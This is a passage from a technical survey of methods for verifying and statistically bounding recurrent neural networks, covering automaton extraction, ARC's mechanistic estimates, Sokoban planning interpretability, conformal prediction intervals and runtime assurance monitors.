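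Their remedy changes the training instead of restricting the weights. At regular intervals, the program replaces the network's state with one calculated from the real data, which also stops the gradient from growing further. They suggest an interval near $\ln 2/\lambda_{\max}$, the time in which a small error doubles. For temperature readings from Jena, Germany, $\lambda_{\max}$ is about 0.017, which gives an interval of roughly 41 steps. Intervals near this time worked best on simulated systems and on the temperature data. Gradient clipping did much worse, even with LSTMs.

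Mikhaeil and colleagues judged the networks by whether they reproduced the long-term patterns of the process rather than by the accuracy of individual forecasts. A monitor that keeps receiving measurements has an easier task. Revay and colleagues trained a contracting REN to estimate the state of a simulated combustion-like reaction at 51 points, using a measurement at the centre and the known values at the edges. A copy of the simulation that started from the wrong state never converged to the true state, but the REN's estimate quickly did. A contracting network can therefore track a process that does not contract, as long as the measurements contain enough information to correct the network's estimate.

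### Stable but wrong

Stability limits how a network's outputs change but doesn't make them correct. When Terzi and colleagues used their stable LSTM to control the simulated reactor, the LSTM's estimate settled at a slightly wrong value whenever the pH was near 8. Their proof that the controller reaches its target assumes that the reactor behaves exactly like the LSTM, and here it did not. Bonassi and colleagues warn that a stable LSTM can still produce physically meaningless outputs if its training data were too limited, so they add a separate safety check based on random sampling.

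A contracting glucose forecaster could recover from any starting state and barely react to sensor noise, yet always predict 40 units too high. This constant error cancels when we subtract one run from another, so we can't detect it from a bound on the difference between runs.

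## Can we find out what a trained recurrent network computes?

A description of what a forecaster computes could reveal constant errors that a stability bound misses. To find one, some researchers replace the network with a simpler machine that behaves like it, while others try to read the algorithm directly from the weights. Both approaches work on small examples and give partial answers for larger networks. Researchers disagree about whether understanding a large network could ever lead to a proof.

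### Replacing the network with a finite automaton

A finite automaton has a fixed list of states, and two are enough to track whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones. Standard algorithms can determine whether two automata agree on strings of every length. If an automaton matched a recurrent network on all strings, we could verify the automaton instead.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use L*, a 1987 learning algorithm that builds an automaton from the answers to two types of query. A membership query asks whether the network accepts a particular string, and running the network gives the answer. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on all strings. If it doesn't, the answer must include a string on which they differ.

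Equivalence queries are the hard part, because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by building another automaton from the network's hidden states. Their program divides the space of hidden states into regions, initially a single region, and treats each one as a state. It then compares this automaton with the one from L*. When the two classify a string differently, the program runs the network on it. If L*'s automaton was wrong, the program returns the string to L* as a counterexample. If the region automaton was wrong, some region contains hidden states that behave differently, so the program splits it. The process ends when the automata agree or time runs out.

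For seven small benchmark languages, this method recovered the correct automaton from each trained network in under two seconds. An older method divides the range of each hidden-state entry into intervals in advance. Even two intervals per entry give $2^{50}$ regions for a network with 50 hidden units. On networks that the new method handled within 30 seconds, the older one often produced over 60,000 states without finishing.

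The extraction also found mistakes that ordinary tests had missed. One LSTM had learned to recognise simple email addresses and was right on all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. The program soon found that the LSTM also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. A GRU had learned to check whether parentheses balance and made no mistakes on about 44,600 training strings. Each counterexample extended L*'s result by one more level of nesting, until the program found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted.

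Any mistake found this way is real, because the program has run the network on the string. But when the two automata agree, they may both differ from the network, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge. The method also works poorly on networks that have learned something complicated. For the email LSTM, it produced an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings.

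In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues built a system that converts a trained recurrent network into a finite state machine and then into readable Python code. It solved 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks.

### What a proof about the surrogate transfers

An automaton that stands in for a network is a surrogate. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, check a surrogate against the specification while L* is still building it. Let $R$ be the set of strings that the network accepts, $H$ the set that the surrogate accepts, and $A$ the set that the specification allows. The goal is to show that

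$$R \subseteq H \subseteq A.$$

An exact algorithm checks whether $H \subseteq A$. If it finds a string that the surrogate accepts and the specification forbids, the program runs the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, the network has violated the specification. If the network rejects it, the surrogate was wrong and L* corrects it.

If $H \subseteq A$ holds, the program still has to check whether $R \subseteq H$, which it can do only by testing random strings. The surrogate is therefore proved to meet the specification, but the evidence that the network meets it is statistical. With the settings used in the experiments, "property satisfied" means, with 99.95% confidence, that fewer than one random string in 2,000 violates the specification. Long strings are rare in such a sample, so a network that fails only on long strings could easily pass.

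Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained LSTMs on 30 random automata and checked 138 specifications, with a ten-minute limit for each. They compared their method with random testing and with extracting a complete automaton before checking it.

| Method | Specifications with a mistake found | Average time | Average length of counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 symbols |
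| Extract first, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 symbols |
| Check during extraction | 109 | 21 s | 11 symbols |

Random testing found the most mistakes, but it took longer and its counterexamples were hard to interpret. A short counterexample can reveal a pattern. In one case, the network wrongly accepted "abcee", and the surrogate returned to the same state after reading "abce". Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated "abce" up to 100 times, and the network accepted every version. They found repeating mistakes like this behind 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

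A surrogate can be useful for finding mistakes even if it is a poor copy. In a further test on seven networks that judged possible chains of contact between people, surrogates with an average of two states were enough to find errors. A proof of correctness needs a surrogate that matches the network much more closely. These methods also assume a finite alphabet, so applying them to a glucose monitor would mean treating each of the 361 possible readings as a symbol or grouping the readings into ranges. Grouping could hide the small differences that a robustness specification is about.

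### A network with ten weights

Reading the algorithm from the weights doesn't require an alphabet. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a set of small networks meant as test cases for this approach. It contains recurrent networks and Transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC argues that nobody will fully understand a model with billions of parameters until it is easy to understand one with a few hundred.

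The networks that ARC has studied most read $n$ numbers and have to find the position of the second-largest. They have one layer of $d$ ReLU units and no biases:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t), \qquad y = W_y h_n, \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

The answer is the position of the largest entry of $y$. With two units and two inputs, the network has 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 weights. The second-largest of two numbers is simply the smaller one, and ARC found weights that solve this task perfectly:

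$$W_x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_h = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 3. The first state is ReLU(1, −1) = (1, 0). The second is ReLU(−1 + 3, 1 − 3) = (2, 0), and the output is (2, −2). The first entry is larger, so the network correctly picks the first number.

We can prove that the network works for every pair. After the first input, the state is $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1))$, whose first entry minus its second is always $x_1$. Multiplying the state by $W_h$ therefore gives $(-x_1, x_1)$. Adding the new input gives $(x_2 - x_1,\ x_1 - x_2)$ before the ReLU, and the readout then restores these two values. The first entry is larger whenever $x_1 < x_2$.

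The trained ten-weight network has nearly the same structure, with less exact weights. ARC divided the plane of possible inputs into six wedges, in each of which the network is linear, so that the difference between its outputs has the form $a_1x_1 - a_2x_2$ with positive coefficients. In four wedges, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger to show that the answer is always right. The other two contain the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the correct answer changes. There the coefficients agree only to within about one part in 2,048, so the network's boundary is tilted from the true one by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The two wrong slivers together cover 1/2,048 of the $2\pi$ radians around the origin. The inputs come from a bell curve that favours no direction, so the error rate should be about

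$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2{,}048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000},$$

which is very close to the measured rate.

### Estimating accuracy without samples

ARC calls a calculation like this a mechanistic estimate, because it deduces the accuracy from the network's structure instead of inferring it from examples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network whose average output is 0 according to a rough analysis. Suppose someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampling estimate of the average would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would use 1 for those 100 inputs and 0 for all the others, until someone finds a reason in the weights for the others to give 1 too.

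Random sampling is a strong alternative to mechanistic methods for estimating a network's accuracy. If the accuracy is $p$, an estimate from $N$ random inputs has an average squared error of $p(1-p)/N$. For the 432-weight network in AlgZoo, with an accuracy of 95.3%, 10,000 samples give a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. Each run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so the whole estimate takes about 29 million, a tiny amount for a modern computer. ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of a network, a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

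For the ten-weight network, the mechanistic estimate takes a handful of operations, whereas measuring an error rate of 1 in 13,000 takes tens of thousands of samples. ARC also applies a stricter test, surprise accounting, which counts in bits the facts about the weights that the explanation has to take as given. The total here is 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in four wedges and 22 for the near-equality in the other two. An explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the amount of optimisation, also in bits, that went into selecting the weights. ARC thinks this is plausibly true here.

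### From 32 weights to 432

The next network has four units and 32 weights, reads three numbers, and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat many regions together, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC considers this network more or less understood, and used the analysis to hand-build a version that is 99.99% accurate.

Checking the linear regions one by one soon becomes impossible, because each combination of active and inactive ReLUs can produce a separate region. A network with 16 units that reads ten numbers has up to $2^{160}$ combinations (about $10^{48}$). Many of these can never occur, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Checking them all would take far more computation than sampling, and the list of checks would be much longer than the list of weights it was meant to explain.

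This 16-unit network has 432 weights, and ARC has only a partial explanation of it. Two of its neurons keep track of the largest number so far. If we call them $p$ and $q$, their updates are approximately

$$p_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_{t-1} + q_{t-1}), \qquad q_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - p_{t-1} - q_{t-1}).$$

For the inputs 3, 1 and 5, the pair $(p, q)$ goes from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2). The sum $p + q$ is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative, and $q$ is how much the latest input raised that sum. Three other neurons use this pair. Two of them calculate the largest number with one recent input left out, and all three subtract the latest input. Leaving out an input lowers the maximum only if that input was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

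ARC extended this idea to a hand-built network with 22 units that is 99% accurate, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one. The remaining 11 neurons are mostly densely connected, and the approximation errors grow as the neurons get more complex. ARC has therefore posed an open challenge to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically at least as well as sampling does.

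Several readers responded in the comments. One found that the recurrent inputs to four neurons depend almost linearly on the two largest numbers so far, with coefficients that vary with how long ago the largest arrived. Martin Keane found that setting all inputs except the two largest to zero makes the network 100% accurate, which suggests that the smaller numbers interfere and cause its mistakes. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy. He then worked out which ReLUs are active at each step, so that a single matrix can replace several steps. These findings explain more of the network's behaviour, but Keane was unsure whether his work met the terms of the challenge, and neither set of comments included an accuracy estimate.

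ARC has since beaten sampling on a different kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies feedforward networks with random weights. Its method calculates how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, starting with means and correlations and adding finer corrections, instead of running inputs through the network. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions had a squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, whereas that many samples would usually include no such event.

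With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues list as open problems networks that are narrow, very deep or trained, or that have dependent weights. The 432-weight network is trained, has only 16 units and reuses the same weights in ten successive layers when unrolled, so the new results do not settle the challenge.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

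Researchers have partly explained a recurrent network about 3,000 times as large. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The network has three layers of LSTM cells. Each layer is arranged like the board, with 32 cells for every square, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move. It learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board.

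In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the cell states. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal values, to predict the direction in which a box would next leave each square. The probes did far better with the cell states than with the board alone. The predicted directions formed connected paths that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it. Changing the plan inside the network could change its moves.

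In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found similar results for a version with 1.29 million parameters. They could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. This suggests that it used the circles to gain time for computation.

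In the most detailed account, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels without using trained probes. A channel is one cell of a layer, repeated on every square. They found that 59 of the channels store paths. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. The weights between channels extend each path by about one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths for the same box compete, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger path remains.

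Several experiments support this account. Erasing the stored values of the 59 path channels at each step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the network solve a 40 × 40 puzzle, although it had been trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

It is less clear whether the network searches among alternatives. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found no values assigned to competing plans and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not. Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance to a search that runs in both directions at once. The 2025 study supports this view, since the strength of a path's channels acts roughly like a value when paths compete.

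The explanation is good enough to predict and steer the agent, but it is not complete enough for a proof, because twenty-one channels have no known function. To certify that the agent never pushes a box into a corner that makes the puzzle unsolvable, someone would have to show that these channels cannot change the agent's decision on any allowed board.

### Proofs or revisable estimates

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a network can shorten a proof about it. They trained small Transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The trained models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. Gross and colleagues used different amounts of this explanation to prove lower limits on the models' accuracy:

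| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the model's division into three parts | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Trying every input takes about four million times as much computation as the proof that uses the model's division into three parts. The proof needs so much less because the order of the numbers hardly affects the model's output, so checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough to bound its behaviour on the rest.

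The best argument for such proofs is that a mistaken explanation cannot produce a false guarantee. If an explanation leaves out something important, the proof must assume the worst case for that part, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for grading explanations of any network. The guaranteed accuracy measures how much of the network's performance the explanation accounts for, and the computation the proof requires measures how simple the explanation is.

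ARC supported this work but concludes from it, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, even when the interactions have nothing to do with how the network works. The worst-case total of many small effects is far larger than the typical total, as with sensor errors in the helicopter's network, and a proof has to allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues also identify this accumulation of errors as a key obstacle. It may be worse in a recurrent network, where unexplained errors re-enter the calculation at every step.

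The alternative is to assume that the unexplained parts have no pattern until someone points one out. For example, if the digits of π have no special pattern, about a tenth of them should be zeros, and we can accept that estimate without a proof. ARC calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation and accepts that new evidence may overturn it. When ARC applied this approach to the Transformer that Gross and colleagues studied, its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved limits.

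ARC is mainly interested in failures too rare to test for. If a disaster requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, multiplying the probabilities gives $10^{-18}$. Measuring such a rate directly would take about $10^{18}$ trials. A reliable method for calculations like this could help with targets such as aviation's one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. But the calculation assumes that the events are independent. If all three have the same cause, such as a faulty sensor, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC hopes that a thorough search would find such a connection, whereas a proof of the estimate would have to rule it out.

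ARC's objection is strongest for guarantees about everything a large network does. It has less force against local robustness certificates for LSTMs with 32 or 64 units, because verifiers can sometimes produce these certificates without anyone understanding the network. A heuristic estimate cannot replace such a certificate, because an estimated error rate of one in a billion still allows a dangerous output near the input an engineer needs to protect.

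## What can be guaranteed when a proof is out of reach?

Most of the LSTMs that verifiers have certified are small and run for a few dozen steps at most. For a larger network or a longer run, engineers can instead use tests to bound how often the network fails, for example "on at most 1% of runs, with 99.9% confidence". Such bounds are easy to obtain, but they hold only if the inputs in service come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Engineers can also leave the network unproved and add a simple, checked device that can override its output.

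### Counting failures in random runs

Suppose that we draw $n$ input sequences at random, run the network on each, and find that a share $\hat p$ of the runs violates the specification. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, limits how far this share is likely to be from the true probability $p$:

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

If we accept a probability $\delta$ of being wrong, we need

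$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. To estimate the failure probability to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, we set $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, which gives about 38,000 runs. Nothing in the formula depends on the network, so the same number is enough for an LSTM with 64 units or one with 64,000. A longer sequence makes each run slower but doesn't increase the number of runs.

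Making the error margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. Estimating the probability to within 0.001 takes 3.8 million runs. When failures are rare, it takes fewer runs to check that no run fails and then apply the $3/n$ rule from the section on safety rules.

The inequality requires independent runs. One badly fitted sensor can spoil all 288 of a patient's readings from one day, so those readings don't count as 288 independent trials. The runs must also come from the distribution the network will face in service, and that distribution must stay the same. If a clinic tests a glucose forecaster on adults and then starts treating children, the estimate still applies only to adults.

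### A range for the output of an LSTM

Sampling can also find a range that the output rarely leaves. Bonassi and colleagues did this for their five-unit LSTM model of a chemical reactor, using a technique called the scenario method. They ran the LSTM on $N$ random scenarios, each with its own input signal and starting state, and took the largest output from any of them as the limit. If

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right),$$

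then with confidence $1-\beta$, a new scenario exceeds the limit with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. Here $d$ is the number of quantities that the method has to choose, which is 1 for a single limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, the formula gives 2,964 scenarios.

A single limit needs fewer scenarios. The limit can be too low only if all $N$ scenarios miss the worst 1%, which has a probability of $0.99^N$. With 1,375 scenarios, this probability is below one in a million.

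Each scenario covered 2,000 time steps, or about five and a half hours of operation. The flow of alkaline liquid jumped to a random level, stayed there for between 5 and 33 minutes, and jumped again. Bonassi and colleagues repeated the test for ten sizes of jump and found that the LSTM's output stayed in almost the same range as the simulated reactor's. The LSTM was input-to-state stable, so its output was guaranteed to stay bounded, but the bound calculated from the stability proof can be much too loose. The bound obtained from the scenarios is tighter but applies only to signals of this kind, so it would not cover a plant operator changing the flow in slow ramps.

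### Hidden states that no history produces

A scenario starts from a known set of states and runs forward, but sometimes we want to check a single moment in a long run. For example, when a robot is next to an obstacle, we may want to know whether anything in its past could make it drive into the obstacle. The hidden state carries that past, so we have to consider every hidden state the robot could have when it arrives there.

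Many verifiers enclose these states in a box, with a separate range for each number. Suppose that one memory unit is 1 if the robot's first turn was to the left and another is 1 if it was to the right. Once the robot has turned, its memory is (1, 0) or (0, 1). The box around these two points also contains (1, 1), which would mean that the first turn was both left and right. Such a state never occurred in training and the network may do anything there, so a verifier can report a collision that no real history would cause.

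Marzari and Marchesini built a tool called RNN-ProVe to estimate what share of the possible hidden states leads to a violation. They proved that calculating this share exactly is #P-hard. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, such as finding how many solutions a sudoku has instead of whether it has one. Their proof uses the case of a single step with a fixed observation, where the hidden state is the only input to an ordinary feedforward function. Measuring the share of inputs that violate a property of this function is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle.

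RNN-ProVe therefore estimates the share in three stages:

1. While the network learns its task by trial and error, the tool records each situation together with the hidden state in which the network arrived there.
2. It trains a second network, a classifier, to judge whether a given hidden state can occur in a given situation.
3. It draws hidden states at random from the box, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and counts how many lead to a forbidden action.

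The error margin has a part for each source of error:

$$\varepsilon = \hat e + \varepsilon_{\text{clf}} + \varepsilon_{\text{ver}}.$$

The term $\hat e$ is the classifier's measured error rate on held-out examples. Hoeffding's inequality gives the other two terms, which allow for chance error in that measurement ($\varepsilon_{\text{clf}}$) and in the count of violations ($\varepsilon_{\text{ver}}$). If the measured error rate is 1%, a total margin of 5% leaves 2% for each of these two terms. Achieving this with 99.9% confidence takes 10,368 held-out examples and the same number of accepted hidden states.

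Marzari and Marchesini tested GRUs that steer an agent through a grid with obstacles in about a fifth of its squares. The agent sees only the neighbouring squares. In a second task, two agents have to push an object together, and the reported result is for the agent with more violations. For comparison, they adapted the linear bounds of Ko and colleagues to use the same classifier, and also tried plain sampling from the box without a classifier. The RNN-ProVe results use a million random draws and have 99% confidence.

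| Task | GRU units | Linear bounds with classifier | Sampling without classifier | RNN-ProVe | Error margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1.43% | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.0% |
| 8 × 8 grid | 8 | 13.01% | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05% |
| 16 × 16 grid | 12 | no result in 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61% |
| Box, 10 × 10 | 16 | not applicable | not tested | 1.18% | 1.76% |
| Box, 20 × 20 | 32 | not applicable | not tested | 1.73% | 2.12% |

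The linear bounds took over three minutes on the smallest grid and more than 17 minutes on the next, while RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds on every task. Without the classifier, most of the violations on the 4 × 4 grid came from impossible hidden states.

In the last three rows the margin is larger than the estimate, so the true share could be zero. More samples would not help much on the 16 × 16 grid, because the classifier's 1.64% error rate makes up most of the 2.61% margin.

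The guarantee depends heavily on the classifier. On the 4 × 4 grid, Marzari and Marchesini could determine exactly which hidden states were possible, and using this exact set changed the linear-bounds result only from 1.43% to 1.44%. They had no such check on the larger tasks. Three separately trained classifiers gave almost the same estimates, but the held-out examples used to measure error came from the same training runs as the other examples. If a hidden state can occur in use but never arose in training, the classifier may reject it, and the measured error rate would not include that mistake.

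The formula also adds the classifier's error rate to the margin as if mistakes were spread evenly across all draws. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier accepted only about 13% of the random draws. If it were wrong on 1.64% of all draws, and every mistake were accepting an impossible state, about 13% of the accepted states would be impossible.

Finally, the result is a share of hidden states, not a rate of accidents. On the 8 × 8 grid, 13% of the accepted states led to a forbidden action, but the agent may be in those states rarely or most of the time. The method also needs a finite list of situations and observations, so a glucose controller would first have to group its readings into ranges.

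### Intervals from past errors

For a forecaster, the useful guarantee is often an interval that contains the true value with a stated probability, called the coverage. Conformal prediction calculates this interval from the forecaster's past errors. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, engineers train the forecaster on some of the data and measure its errors on the rest. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, they sort the $m$ errors by size, smallest first, and take the one in position $(m+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. The interval extends by that amount on each side of the forecast.

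Suppose that a glucose forecaster's last ten errors, sorted by size, were

$$2,\ 3,\ 5,\ 6,\ 8,\ 9,\ 11,\ 14,\ 18,\ 30.$$

For 80% coverage, the position is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9. The ninth error is 18, so a forecast of 120 gets the interval from 102 to 138. For 90% coverage, we use the tenth error, and the interval runs from 90 to 150. For 95% coverage, we would need an eleventh error, which we don't have. A 95% interval requires at least 19 past errors.

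The proof is short. The next error will be the eleventh. If all orders of the eleven errors are equally likely, the next one has the same chance of being the smallest, the second smallest and so on, so the probability that it is among the nine smallest is 9/11, or about 82%. The argument works for any forecaster, though a bad one gets wide intervals.

Data are exchangeable if every order is equally likely, which is not true of the readings in a time series. Large errors tend to follow one another, for instance while a patient has a fever, and a prediction interval based on last week's small errors is then too narrow.

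Even so, the method often works well on time series. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why. They assume a stationary series, meaning that its statistical pattern doesn't change over time, and a forecaster that uses the last $L$ observations. With $n$ past observations, the coverage is at least

$$1 - \alpha - \left(\frac{\tau + L}{n - L + 1} + 2\beta(\tau)\right)$$

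for any gap $\tau$ from 0 to $n - 2L$. The number $\beta(\tau)$ measures how strongly the data after a gap of $\tau$ steps still depend on the data before it, and is zero if they are independent.

For example, suppose a glucose forecaster uses the last three hours, or 36 readings, and readings more than a day apart are independent. With 10,000 past readings, $\tau = 288$ gives a coverage loss of at most 324/9,965, or about 3.3 percentage points, so a 90% interval has at least 86.7% coverage. If the forecaster was trained on the part of the series just before those readings, the loss could be about 3.6 points. An earlier bound for forecasters without memory shrinks only as the square root of $\tau/n$, which is about 17 points here. Barber and Pananjady proved that their bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor, because some series do lose that much coverage.

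An LSTM satisfies the requirement of a fixed $L$ if it resets its memory before every window. If it runs continuously, it uses its whole history, so $L$ grows with $n$ and the bound becomes useless. A contracting network comes close to satisfying the requirement because the influence of old inputs fades at a guaranteed rate, but the theorem doesn't cover the small influence that remains.

*Leave a Window Out* (2026) describes the split version as typically requiring the least computation. It also lists several newer methods that directly use the way errors follow one another.

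### One patient among many

Hospitals have records from many patients, and these may be exchangeable even if the readings within each record depend on each other. Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar, in *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting*, treat each whole series as one example. Their LSTM predicts all $H$ future steps at once, and they calculate a separate interval for each step from the forecast errors for other patients at that step.

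If each of 12 intervals misses 10% of the time, the chance that at least one misses may be much higher. To keep that chance at or below $\alpha$ over $H$ steps, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues allow each step a miss rate of only $\alpha/H$. The chance of any miss is at most the sum of the separate chances, so all $H$ intervals contain the true values with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For 12 steps and 90% coverage, each interval may miss at most 0.83% of the time, which requires records from at least 119 other patients.

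This method was compared with two others that also use LSTMs. One learns quantiles directly, and the other, called dropout, randomly switches off units and measures how much the forecasts vary. The target was 90%.

| Data | Steps ahead | Conformal | Quantiles | Dropout | Average width, conformal | Average width, quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cell counts | 2 | 94.0% | 89.3% | 40.2% | 20.6 | 16.2 |
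| Brain signals | 10 | 96.5% | 48.0% | 3.3% | 61.9 | 21.4 |
| Covid-19 cases by district | 50 | 89.7% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 734 | 137 |

Only the conformal intervals reached or nearly reached the target on all three datasets, and they were also by far the widest. Without the division by $H$, their joint coverage on the brain signals fell to 59.4%.

Another problem with the Covid-19 result is that the theorem supports no finite interval for it. With 50 steps and 100 districts set aside for measuring errors, the formula gives position 101 × 0.998 = 100.8, which rounds up to 101. There are only 100 errors, so the 89.7% is only a measurement.

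At each step, every patient gets an interval of the same width, so a patient's intervals don't widen even if their forecasts have been wrong all week. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (2022) similarly objects that the method ignores the temporal information when it builds intervals for different steps.

### Adjusting the interval in operation

If the pattern of the data changes in unknown ways, past errors guarantee nothing about the next one. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the interval as they go. Their method starts with the desired miss rate $\alpha$ and changes the working rate $\alpha_t$ after every observation:

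$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the true value was outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and their step size $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

They proved that for any data whatsoever, the share of misses over $T$ steps differs from $\alpha$ by at most

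$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

The proof depends on $\alpha_t$ staying within a bounded range. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide, so the next value cannot miss and $\alpha_t$ rises. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty, so the next value must miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. Since each hit and each miss moves $\alpha_t$ by a known amount, the rises from hits and the falls from misses must roughly cancel over time.

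With these settings the bound is $181/T$. After one day of 288 readings it is 0.63, which barely constrains the miss rate. Guaranteeing a miss rate between 9% and 11% takes 18,100 readings, or about 63 days.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily share prices, predicting how strongly a price would move. With a fixed $\alpha$, the intervals for the mortgage company Fannie Mae failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals kept their coverage near 90%, measured over two-year periods.

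*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one, because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. A method that gave an unlimited interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would also satisfy it. The method also needs the true value after each forecast. A glucose monitor gets it from a later reading, but a helicopter has no sensor that could correct its weight estimator.

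### Average coverage and the dangerous case

Suppose that 5% of a patient's glucose values are dangerously low. A 90% interval can miss every one of them and still achieve 90% coverage, as long as it contains 94.7% of the other values. Low values are also the rarest in the training data, so the forecaster's errors on them may well be larger than average.

None of the guarantees described so far rules this out, because Hoeffding's bound averages over runs, the method of Stankevičiūtė and colleagues averages over patients, and the adaptive method averages over time. They also count a miss by 1 unit the same as a miss by 100 units.

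Engineers can calculate a separate interval for a dangerous situation by using only the errors that occurred in it. The ten-error argument then applies within that group, if those errors are exchangeable. The group must be defined by something known when the forecast is made, such as a reading below 80 that is still falling, because nobody knows yet whether the next value will be low. Rare situations also take a long time to provide enough errors. If a situation arises once in 200 days, collecting the 19 errors needed for a 95% interval takes 3,800 days of records. A situation that nobody thought of gets no interval of its own.

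### A monitor that can overrule the network

Runtime assurance uses a simple monitor to check the plant while the network controls it, and to switch to a safe fallback controller before the plant can enter an unsafe state. The proof then has to cover the monitor and the fallback, but not the network.

Suppose an LSTM controls the inlet valve of a water tank whose level must stay below 800 mm. The level can rise by at most 0.5 mm per second, and the valve takes up to 10 seconds to close. A monitor checks the level every second and shuts the valve if the level is above 794 mm. After the last check that found the level acceptable, the water can rise for at most 11 seconds, or 5.5 mm, so it never gets above 799.5 mm. This holds for an LSTM of any size with any hidden state, provided that the sensor and the valve work.

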